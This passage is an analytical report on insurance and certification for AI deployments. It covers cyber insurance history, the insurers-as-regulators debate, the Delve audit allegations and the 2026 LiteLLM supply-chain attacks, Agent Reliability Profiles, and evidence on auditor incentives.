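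Cowbell's new policy is closer to what the retailer needs. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy, announced in November and available from January 1, 2027, for smaller American businesses that use AI agents. It applies to an "AI Incident", which can occur when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. The incident need not involve a hacker, so the policy addresses the gap in cyber insurance. It may pay for investigating the incident, correcting the output and defending claims by outsiders, including claims for bodily injury or property damage.

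Even so, the insurance might not cover all the losses from the agent that misread the returns policy. Its 5,000 wrong refunds are inaccurate output, so they would probably count as an AI Incident. But the cover for money lost in transactions applies only to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures. If the retailer had authorised the agent to issue $80 refunds by itself, the insurer could argue that none of these had occurred. The retailer would then recover the cost of correcting the decisions, but perhaps not the $400,000 in refunds.

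Marsh objects to broad exclusions even where a replacement policy exists. Nick Studer, who runs its risk business, told analysts that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. If a retailer has one policy that excludes losses caused by AI and another that covers them, each insurer could claim that the other should pay. Marsh makes its money arranging insurance for businesses, so it has an interest in keeping their cover broad. But the heater fire supports its point, because the manufacturer's defect, the agent's advice and the shopper's decision to keep using the heater all contributed to the fire.

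The largest specialist policies have a $50 million limit, which would be ample for most losses at a small retailer, if the wording covers them and the premium is affordable. It is far too little for the largest model providers. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

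## The record of cyber insurance in reducing risk

Abraham and Sharkey predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. Their prediction is about what businesses will be able to buy, not whether the insured software will become safer. Cyber insurance is the closest available test of whether it will. Insurers have sold cover for data breaches and attacks on computer systems since the late 1990s, and many of their customers, like the deployers of AI, depend on software that they did not write and cannot fully inspect.

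### A profitable market that pays for few of the losses

The first cyber policies offered narrow protection with very low limits. According to CSIS, ISO then wrote exclusions that removed digital losses from general liability insurance, and a specialist market followed. Between 2013 and 2017, insurers gained claims data they could use to set prices from large breaches at companies such as Target, Anthem and Equifax. By the end of the decade, about twenty years after the first policies, cyber insurance was a mainstream product.

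Insurers now collect about $16 billion a year in cyber premiums worldwide, but Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance pays for only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. Many firms have no cover, and those that do recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. At that rate, an insured retailer would recover $560,000 of the $2 million loss from the data leak in the earlier example.

Such a low share limits moral hazard. A staff review of refunds paid for itself only if the invented retailer bore more than 62.5% of its losses, so at 72% the review would still be worthwhile. But an insurer that pays 28% of the losses saves only $28 when its customer prevents $100 of them, so it has less reason to spend money on making customers safer.

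Cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017 the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but that year's claims came to only 32.4% of premiums, according to Trout. He concludes that insurers price the total risk fairly well, helped by exclusions and low limits for the largest disasters, but that this is little evidence of how well they price an individual customer's risk. An insurer can also make money for years without any of its customers becoming safer, as long as premiums exceed losses.

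### How security controls became a condition of cover

In the 2010s, insurers judged applicants largely by questionnaires, partly because closer inspection cost too much. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so $1 million of cover brings in between $500 and $5,000 a year. That is too little to pay an engineer for a week examining a company's network. CSIS adds that insurers never acquired tools to see inside their customers' systems, so they had to trust most of the answers.

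From 2019, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, became more frequent and more expensive. Insurers' losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, and they quickly raised premiums. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the group that owns the insurance broker Marsh, reports that some companies found it nearly impossible to buy cover. Marsh's specialists identified 12 security controls, and businesses that lacked any of them were more likely to be refused cover. The list included tested backups, staff training and multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. By 2023, insurers treated these controls as minimum requirements.

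Trout's two accounts of this episode differ in emphasis. His 2025 article attributes the losses to the pandemic, which few had expected to cause a surge in cyberattacks. In the 2026 blueprint, he and his co-authors argue that insurers could have blunted the surge by requiring multi-factor authentication earlier. They did not, because insurers competing for customers when premiums were low had little power to impose conditions. Both accounts may be right, since a surge in attacks does more damage to firms with weak defences.

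Insurers' losses later fell back to their earlier share of premiums. The new controls may have helped, but so may the end of the pandemic. Higher premiums also lower this share without preventing attacks.

### Which controls go with fewer claims

Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security control, it divided the rate of cyber incidents among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents at twice the rate of those with it. The table shows some of the highest ratios.

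| Control | Incident rate without it, divided by the rate with it | Companies that had it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on individual devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Testing staff with fake phishing emails every year | 1.76 | 89% |
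| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Multi-factor authentication, one of the controls insurers mentioned most, did much worse than secure settings. Companies that used it for remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data had an incident rate about 31% lower than those that did not. For secure settings, the difference was 82%. Marsh McLennan says companies had previously chosen controls based on expert opinion instead of data. Insurers may therefore have put too much weight on a popular control, although the study measured only how often incidents happened, not how much damage they did.

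The figures are weaker evidence of cause and effect than they appear. Secure settings have the highest ratio, but 96% of companies enforced them, so the ratio depends on the other 4%, which had probably neglected much else. Marsh McLennan examined each control separately, so the ratio also reflects any other precautions that usually accompany secure settings. The two rows on fixing flaws show the same problem. Quick repairs should matter most for critical flaws, yet the ratio is higher for the less urgent ones. Only 24% of companies fixed those within a week, and they were probably the most careful in the sample.

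Companies that required multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts had about 18% more incidents than companies that did not. An extra login step is very unlikely to attract hackers, so the difference probably has another cause. Larger companies may use the control more and be attacked more, or careful companies may detect and report more incidents. The data included reports of incidents that never led to a payment, so better reporting alone would make a company look less secure.

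Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports a smaller difference. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber incident. Rehearsals could help staff contain an attack before it becomes serious, but companies that hold them are also likely to take other precautions.

Evidence that these controls work would not show that insurance makes companies safer, because companies might have adopted them without pressure from an insurer. Marsh McLennan also had no comparison group of uninsured companies. Research on car insurance has come closer to separating the insurer's influence from differences between customers. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but those who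 signed up also became 30% safer once monitoring began. For cyber insurance, researchers could compare similar companies whose policies renew at different times. A company that renewed in January 2021 may have had to meet a new requirement months before one that renewed in December, so researchers could compare their incidents during those months.

### The dispute over insurers as private regulators

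In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of a regulator's work. As Trout summarises their case, insurers assess which precautions are worth taking, monitor customers and investigate accidents. They have reasons to prevent losses, even though people buy insurance out of fear of them. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents. It can also use lower losses to cut premiums and win customers. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

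Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers sometimes reduce harm but often lack the information or the incentive to do so. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 improving a customer's security, which cuts expected claims by $8,000 a year. If a rival takes the customer after one year with a lower premium, the first insurer has lost $2,000 and the rival gets a safer customer for nothing. Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles as regulation, because the part of a loss that the customer bears is uninsured. Trout concedes that they have a point, but cites evidence that even small deductibles can change behaviour.

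Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, apply the record of cyber insurance to AI. By CSIS's account, they conclude that cyber insurance largely failed as a form of regulation. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that by routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers may have financed the criminals whose attacks they insured against.

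An insurer can have good reason to pay a ransom even when paying ransoms makes everyone less safe. Suppose criminals demand $300,000 and rebuilding an insured company's systems would cost $800,000. If the criminals keep their word, paying saves the insurer $500,000, but the money also helps them attack companies that other insurers cover. Insurers that cover kidnapping face the same problem and have handled it better. Trout cites research that attributes this to the small number of firms in that market, which makes it easier for them to hold ransoms down together.

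Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing the harm from breaches. After a breach, an insurer may hire lawyers who keep damaging findings secret. The secrecy reduces what the policyholder owes victims, but it also prevents other companies from learning from the mistake. Trout and colleagues, who favour a larger role for insurers, acknowledge that some insurers have helped policyholders hide such findings. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on the Institute for Law & AI's website, an AIUC employee left open whether AI insurers would spread good practice or merely shield their customers from liability.

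Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find an individual AI company's risk even harder to price. Insurers would probably rely on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and sector. Trout answers that crude prices can still do some good. If an insurer charged the invented retailer for each refund request its agent handled, the retailer would have a reason to automate fewer decisions, but not to make the agent more accurate, because greater accuracy would not lower its premium.

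CSIS's paper credits insurers, in its history of insurance, with determining what corporate security looked like in practice, but later accepts that cyber insurance failed as a regulator. Both can be true if insurers decided which security controls companies had to report having, but didn't find out whether the companies' answers were true or the controls worked.

### Trout's two-step test

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries and not in others. He starts by asking whether firms would take too little care without insurance. A firm may do so because it cannot pay for the harm it causes, expects a government rescue, or has overconfident managers. It may also underinvest in safety research because rivals can copy the results. If none of these problems exists, insurers have nothing to correct and can only add moral hazard.

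Trout then asks whether insurers are able and motivated to correct firms that take too little care. The answer depends on the customers, the type of risk, the insurer and the amount of competition. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts prevent more losses than moral hazard causes. Trout does not quantify either effect, so applying this test requires judgment.

Vendors of AI services already have a reason to reduce routine failures. If the refund agent makes too many mistakes, the retailer can change vendors and shoppers can buy elsewhere. Trout finds that liability, and therefore liability insurance, adds less when the victims are customers. Insurers can do more to reduce harm to outsiders, such as a publisher whose text the agent copies, because outsiders cannot protect themselves by changing suppliers.

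The main exception is a failure that buyers cannot see in advance. For example, a retailer may be unable to tell an accurate agent from a poor one before signing a contract. An insured warranty or a certificate tied to insurance can help the retailer choose, but mostly because the agent is tested before the sale, not because the retailer is supervised afterwards.

Small policies are an obstacle at the second step. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Armilla's assessment of the refund agent would cost more than the retailer's whole premium. If 500 retailers used the same agent, one $10,000 assessment would cost $20 per retailer. Insurers therefore have more reason to examine the agent closely when they insure its vendor, which also has better records of how the agent performs.

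Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Trout reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it and at best reduced it slightly. Insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks, however, appears to have reduced harm. He also finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. A mutual's customers keep the savings when losses fall, so it has less reason to fear that a rival will benefit from its work to prevent losses.

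Trout considers a law that would require many AI developers and deployers to insure against a wide range of harms, with coverage limits of around $100 million. He expects it to do "little if anything" for overall welfare. His scepticism is more persuasive because such a law would probably bring customers to his employer. He would instead require only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each in cover against specified catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer. That proposal would leave the refund agent's errors to contracts and ordinary competition.

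### Electrical safety and anaesthesia

Supporters of regulation by insurance often cite examples from older risks. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer building. The 2026 blueprint relies more on two later examples, electrical testing and anaesthesia.

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894. It wrote safety standards for electrical equipment and tested products against them. No law required manufacturers to comply, but insurers, shops and wholesale buyers came to expect the UL mark. Building and electrical codes later gave the tests legal force. In 1896, fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts many of those codes. The insurers could not have achieved as much alone, because only governments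 could make the codes binding on people without insurance.

The blueprint's main evidence that this system saves lives is much more recent and concerns a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL published a standard for the device in 1996, and the American electrical code required it from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of roughly 27%.

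The device may have caused part of that fall, but wiring and appliances also changed over those 23 years, and electrical codes apply mainly to new work. Insurers' contribution is even harder to isolate, because they no longer fund UL. They can take credit for founding an organisation that later proved useful, but the fire figures do not show how many fires their money or premiums prevented.

Malpractice insurance for anaesthesia is a closer parallel to proposals for AI. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting files on closed claims. Doctors used them to work out what had gone wrong and recommend safer practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed the recommendations. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

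The insurers' files were valuable because no single hospital had enough deaths to learn from. At a death rate of 1 in 10,000, a hospital that anaesthetised 5,000 patients a year would expect one death every two years. An insurer covering 200 such hospitals would see about 100 deaths a year and could look for common causes.

Trout and colleagues say that the project, together with the work of mutual insurers, is widely regarded as a major driver of the improvement, but they do not estimate how much it contributed. Monitoring equipment, drugs and training also improved over the same decades, and the doctors' own society helped run the project. Insurers supplied the evidence and a financial reward, but doctors had to change how they treated patients. No one can tell from the figures how many of the nine in ten deaths avoided were due to the insurers. Trout and colleagues also report that death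 and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%, but that share would also have fallen if patients had made more claims for minor injuries.

Routine AI errors resemble anaesthetic accidents more than ransomware in that usually nobody is trying to cause them. A hacker looks for a way around each new control, while a mistake in reading a returns policy does not adapt to avoid detection. But a lesson about an AI refund agent may be out of date after the next model update, whereas one about anaesthesia can remain useful for decades.

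### Proposals for AI incident data and verified controls

CSIS and the industry blueprint both call for insurers to have shared incident data from the start. Cyber insurers kept theirs private because each hoped it would help them set better prices. American law already allows insurers to pool claims data, but several large cyber insurers formed a partnership to do so only in 2021. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less reason to keep data private, because it will lose its value within months. If they are right, a shared database would not stay useful for long either.

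The blueprint's database would record the type of AI system, the underlying model, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause, along with any technical logs. CSIS would put a database at NIST and model it on a successful aviation scheme, in which pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports of near misses every year. They report because NASA removes identifying details and they get some protection from penalties. CSIS would make reporting compulsory for severe AI incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, since firms are least likely to volunteer those. Schwarcz and Wolff, despite their doubts about insurers, also want regulators to require standardised incident data.

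To set prices, researchers would need to know how many agents are in use and what they do, as well as how many incidents occur. Suppose the database contains 50 serious errors by agents whose decisions a person reviews and 100 by agents that work alone. If 10,000 agents have a reviewer and 40,000 do not, the reviewed agents have an error rate of 0.5%, twice the 0.25% rate of the others, even though they made fewer errors in total. Their rate might be higher because they handle riskier work. A voluntary reporting scheme cannot provide the number of agents in use or describe their work. Insurers could supply some of this information from their policy records, as the blueprint recommends, and model providers could supply usage data.

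Both proposals also call for someone to check customers' controls instead of trusting a questionnaire. The blueprint suggests starting with limits on the tools and data an AI agent can reach, much as cyber insurers eventually insisted on multi-factor authentication. Insurers would require regular tests, as AIUC-1 already does, and model providers could help confirm that an agent's safeguards were still on.

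An insurer that demanded such tests could lose customers to one that did not, as happened in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, should impose the same minimum requirements on all of them. Cyber insurers pass on about half their premiums to reinsurers, which gives reinsurers considerable power over them. Insurers would find it harder to agree on requirements among themselves, because competition law restricts what rivals can decide together.

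CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to do the checking. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows the state to license up to five such organisations from July 2027, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored CSIS's research, so the university's evaluation will be more informative than CSIS's support. The evaluation would be most useful if it compared losses at checked and unchecked companies, the kind of evidence that cyber insurance never produced.

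CSIS's other two proposals address gaps in cover. Under the first, state insurance regulators would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring its syndicates to make similar declarations about cyber losses in 2020. Under the second, Congress would prepare a federal fund for catastrophic losses, which would pay only after developers' own insurance and an industry pool had run out. These measures could clarify and expand cover, but neither would give the refund agent's vendor much reason to reduce its errors.

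CSIS recommends protecting compulsory reports from discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Firms would report more honestly if they knew a victim's lawyers could not read the reports. But the protection could also deprive a victim of the best evidence of what went wrong, as the secrecy of cyber investigations has done. A law could reduce this risk by protecting only the report and leaving the agent's original logs available to the victim.

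## LiteLLM, Delve and what a security certificate proves

Insurers that no longer trust questionnaires need somebody to check the answers. Many software buyers already ask suppliers for an outside auditor's report on their security. LiteLLM, a startup whose software connects applications to AI models, was advertising two such credentials in March 2026 when attackers put malicious code into its product. Days earlier, an anonymous writer had accused Delve, the company that arranged those credentials, of faking credentials for hundreds of customers.

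LiteLLM's software is a gateway that lets developers call more than 100 model providers without writing separate code for each. If the vendor of the invented refund agent used it, shoppers' messages and the vendor's access keys for the model would pass through it.

### The accusation against Delve

TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's page for business customers described the company as certified to two widely used security standards, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. According to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, another startup, Delve, had handled the certification work. Delve sells software that gathers a company's evidence and prepares it for an auditor.

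DeepDelver (2026), the pseudonym of someone who works for one of Delve's customers, alleged in *Delve* that the company supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions and passed them to firms that signed without checking. The allegations draw on draft reports that leaked in late 2025. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used the same text, down to the grammatical errors. Shared text proves little by itself, because audit reports follow a standard form. The more serious allegation is that the reports contained test results before the customers had submitted any evidence.

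Delve replied on March 20 that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. On April 3, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. By then the startup investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme. One founder also admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Delve dropped some audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits.

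Those steps suggest that some of the audits were poor, but Delve has not admitted fraud. No court or professional body appears to have published a finding against Delve or its auditors, and no lawsuit by LiteLLM seems to be public. The accusations also concern Delve's general practice, and nobody has publicly shown that LiteLLM's own reports were false.

### The attack in March

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws, which LiteLLM ran whenever it built a new release. They first used a leaked access token to take over Trivy's own release process, according to Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations*. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it believes the attackers then used credentials stolen through Trivy to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download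 Python software. The upload, on March 24, bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process.

The malicious code searched each computer for passwords and cloud access keys and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. According to SOCRadar, one version ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. Some affected companies may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other AI tools download it automatically.

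PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations had been exposed, but cautioned that this did not prove any of them had been breached. SOCRadar says that later analysis, published in August, found the exposure had begun before the 40-minute window. Six days after the attack, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia (2026), announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek both credentials again, preparing with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and looking for independent auditors.

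### A new report and a second attack

On September 8 LiteLLM published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The announcement says an independent auditor validated the work, but does not name the auditor or give the systems and dates covered. It also says the recertification is complete, although the March plan included ISO 27001 and LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* lists only the SOC 2 report.

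Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on October 21, six weeks after the new report. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when somebody at the company accidentally published a master key for an experimental tool. The company noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On October 10 the attackers used it to enter the tool, where they found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. That token gave them control of everything in the account. They then stole two engineers' tokens, using one to start a release and the other to approve it.

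The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes. It also reached LiteLLM's Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. The company had begun signing its images after March so that customers could check they were genuine. But in October its own release system signed the malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges, so the check would probably have given false assurance.

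The October attack is the better test of what a certificate proves, because nobody seems to have accused the second auditor of anything. People can blame the March attack, fairly or not, on a bad audit.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

The American accountants' professional body created SOC 2. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for matters such as privacy and availability. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. SOC 2 produces an auditor's opinion, not a certificate, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

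ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and chooses from a list of 93 controls, giving reasons for any it leaves out. A certification body then audits the company. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

Before the March attack, a careful auditor applying either standard might have asked whether LiteLLM installed new versions of Trivy automatically, and whether the scanner could reach the credentials for publishing on PyPI. Bastion's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* lists SOC 2 criteria that require companies to assess the risks from outside software and to authorise and test updates to it. But the criteria let each company choose its own safeguards. Running a security scanner on every release would normally count in a company's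 favour, but in this case the attackers got in through the scanner.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company makes 1,000 software changes during the audit period, ten of them without the required approval, and the auditor examines 25 at random. There is about a 78% chance that the sample includes none of the ten. An auditor could have missed the uncancelled key from May in the same way, even if the audit period included that month. The audit may also not have covered the experimental tool that the key opened.

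An honest SOC 2 report is evidence that a company had reasonable controls and mostly followed them. Those controls probably lower the risk of an attack, but they cannot rule one out.

### Whether a customer could recover from the auditor

The company under audit usually pays for the audit. DeepDelver writes that Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Spending the whole $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for either audit. DeepDelver says only an automated scan took place. What LiteLLM paid is not public.

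The audited company's customers rely on the report, but they usually have no contract with the auditor. Suppose the refund agent's vendor chose LiteLLM after reading its SOC 2 report, and the stolen keys led to the $2 million data leak in the earlier example. The vendor would first try to recover its loss from LiteLLM, but the free version's licence would disclaim liability, and a paid contract would probably cap it. The vendor could then try to recover money from the auditor.

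American courts have long limited negligence claims against accountants by outsiders who relied on their reports. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for a careless audit of its borrower, because a single mistake could make accountants liable to an unlimited number of strangers. New York later let outsiders sue if the accountant knew they were relying on the report for a particular purpose and had dealt with them in some way. Many other states allow claims by a limited group of people for whom the accountant knew the report was intended. A business that received LiteLLM's report when checking its suppliers might belong to that group.

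The *Ultramares* court did allow outsiders to sue for fraud, including when accountants vouched for something they did not genuinely believe. Proof that an auditor signed a report without checking anything could therefore give the vendor a much stronger claim than proof of ordinary carelessness.

The vendor would still have to show that it relied on the report and that the false statements caused its loss. If a competent auditor would also have approved LiteLLM, the dishonest one could argue that the vendor would have bought the same software and suffered the same attack anyway. Companies that received LiteLLM inside another tool would have an even weaker claim, because they never saw the report.

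IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable. The retailer could cite its supplier's security report as evidence that it chose the supplier sensibly, but that argument became harder to make for reports arranged through Delve once the accusations were public.

### Why certified parts do not make a certified service

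A SOC 2 report covers only the system the company describes. The company may leave its own suppliers out of that description, and the report usually lists safeguards that customers must operate themselves. The refund service could have clean reports for its cloud host, its model provider and its gateway even if no auditor had looked at the vendor's instructions to the agent or checked who can change the retailer's returns policy.

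The same supplier's product can carry different risks depending on which release a customer uses. In March the attackers compromised only the PyPI package, and customers using LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because it used fixed versions of the software it depended on. A vendor that switched to the Docker image after March would still have been exposed in October if it had installed the new version before LiteLLM removed it. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected that time.

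Software and the controls around it also change after an audit. LiteLLM (2026) counted 583 bug fixes in its September update and 426 in its October update. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but in the week of the October attack, the company let any two engineers start and approve a release to publish fixes faster. An auditor who tested the stricter rule over the summer could have described it accurately, but it no longer applied when the attackers arrived. Jensen and Wang add that the attackers could have removed the stricter rule anyway with the account owner's token.

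Other failures arise from the way separate parts interact. A scanner normally runs inside a company's release system, and that system normally holds publishing credentials. Together, these arrangements let whoever controlled the scanner publish software in LiteLLM's name. Trivy's makers could cancel the leaked token, LiteLLM could keep its credentials away from the scanner, PyPI could remove the malicious package and users could replace their passwords, but no company could do all four. Reid and colleagues describe a similar loss of control when AI agents from different organisations interact.

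The risk of failure also grows with the number of components. If a service has ten, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%. That figure does not include failures in the connections between them.

### Assessing the agent as deployed

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes assessing the whole configuration instead. Each deployed agent would have its own record of what it may do and the evidence supporting that claim. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks and now works with MLCommons, an industry group known for AI benchmarks.

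An Agent Reliability Profile would identify the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools and credentials the agent can use, the environment in which it runs and the person accountable for it. It would also state how independently the agent may act, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what contains it. For the refund agent, the Profile might allow refunds of up to $80 without approval, only on the retailer's own online orders, and forbid changes to the returns policy. It would also require software to block anything else. A tester could disprove the Profile's claims by getting the agent to refund $81 without approval, or by finding that the block existed in the company's documents but not in the running system.

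The draft describes three levels of evidence. At the first, the organisation compiles its own evidence. At the second, it tests the agent in the environment where it runs. At the third, a qualified independent assessor performs the same tests. If DeepDelver is right, some of Delve's customers received first-level evidence that was labelled as third-level.

A Profile would last for a stated period and list the changes that end it early. A new model, an extra tool or wider access could cancel the claim or mean repeating some of the tests. Hsu and colleagues also propose a separate Profile for a shared platform on which an organisation builds many agents. If the platform broke its stated limits, the Profiles of all the agents relying on it would become void, so hundreds of separate approvals could not hide a shared fault.

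The proposal deals better with the refund agent's ordinary errors than with the LiteLLM attacks. If the vendor had repeated its tests after installing the malicious October version, the agent could have handled every test refund correctly while that version stole the vendor's passwords. Hsu and colleagues say that a Profile does not establish whether an organisation's cybersecurity is adequate, so the vendor would still need a security audit.

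Frequent retesting could also be expensive. If the gateway changed every week and each partial retest cost $500, the vendor would spend $26,000 a year, about 22% of the fee it charges the retailer. The draft would reduce this cost by separating changes that affect the claim from those that don't, but somebody has to correctly judge which are which. The draft is also a proposal for financial firms, and there is no evidence yet that agents with Profiles cause fewer losses. If the vendor chooses and pays the third-level assessor, the assessor may have the same reason to be lenient as any other auditor.

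### Evidence from pollution audits and workplace injuries

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

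Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers rechecked a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' ability.

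Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mainly because of reductions at the heaviest polluters. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new system caused the improvement. But the researchers tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much central payment would achieve without the rechecks.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. The factories that paid may have been better run, so this result is less certain than the one from Gujarat.

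Buyers of AI services could copy much of the Gujarat system. If 200 businesses that use the same gateway each contributed $200, they would have $40,000 for an audit and could let a neutral body choose the auditor at random. By contrast, a vendor seeking an AIUC-1 certificate picks its own auditor from an approved list. A second assessor could also repeat some of the tests, chosen at random. If the assessor repeated one in five, an auditor who had invented five results would have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked.

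Rechecking works best for things an assessor can measure again, such as the refund agent's answers to a fixed set of questions. It is less useful for finding a forgotten access key that no one looked for. The Gujarat plants also had a stronger reason to improve than most AI vendors have, because the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could fine or close them. A SOC 2 report normally goes only to the company and its customers, who may want a clean report so the purchase can go ahead.

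The evidence on certified management systems is more encouraging. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace health and safety, and companies hired outside certifiers to audit them against it. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared Bureau of Labor Statistics injury records for American workplaces that obtained the certificate and similar ones that did not.

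Certified workplaces tended to be safer even before they obtained the certificate. Afterwards, their injury and illness cases fell by about 20% relative to the comparison group. A buyer could treat the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace, and the process of obtaining it probably improved safety too. But the researchers could not assign certificates at random, so a new manager who cared about safety might have both sought the certificate and reduced injuries in other ways.

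This result suggests that a process certificate can be worth having even when the company pays the certifier. It may apply to the refund agent's routine mistakes, which a vendor can count, investigate and reduce much as a factory does with injuries. It is harder to apply to attacks like those on LiteLLM, because a software company that cancels four out of five leaked keys can still lose control of its whole release system through the fifth.

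## Texas's AI law and legal defences for following a standard

A certificate normally matters only as much as buyers and insurers decide it does. But a legislature can let a company avoid a penalty or defeat a lawsuit by following a recognised standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which lawyers often cite as an example, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It rewards companies for following NIST's guidance on AI risk, though less than some of the lawyers' summaries suggest.

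### What Texas prohibits

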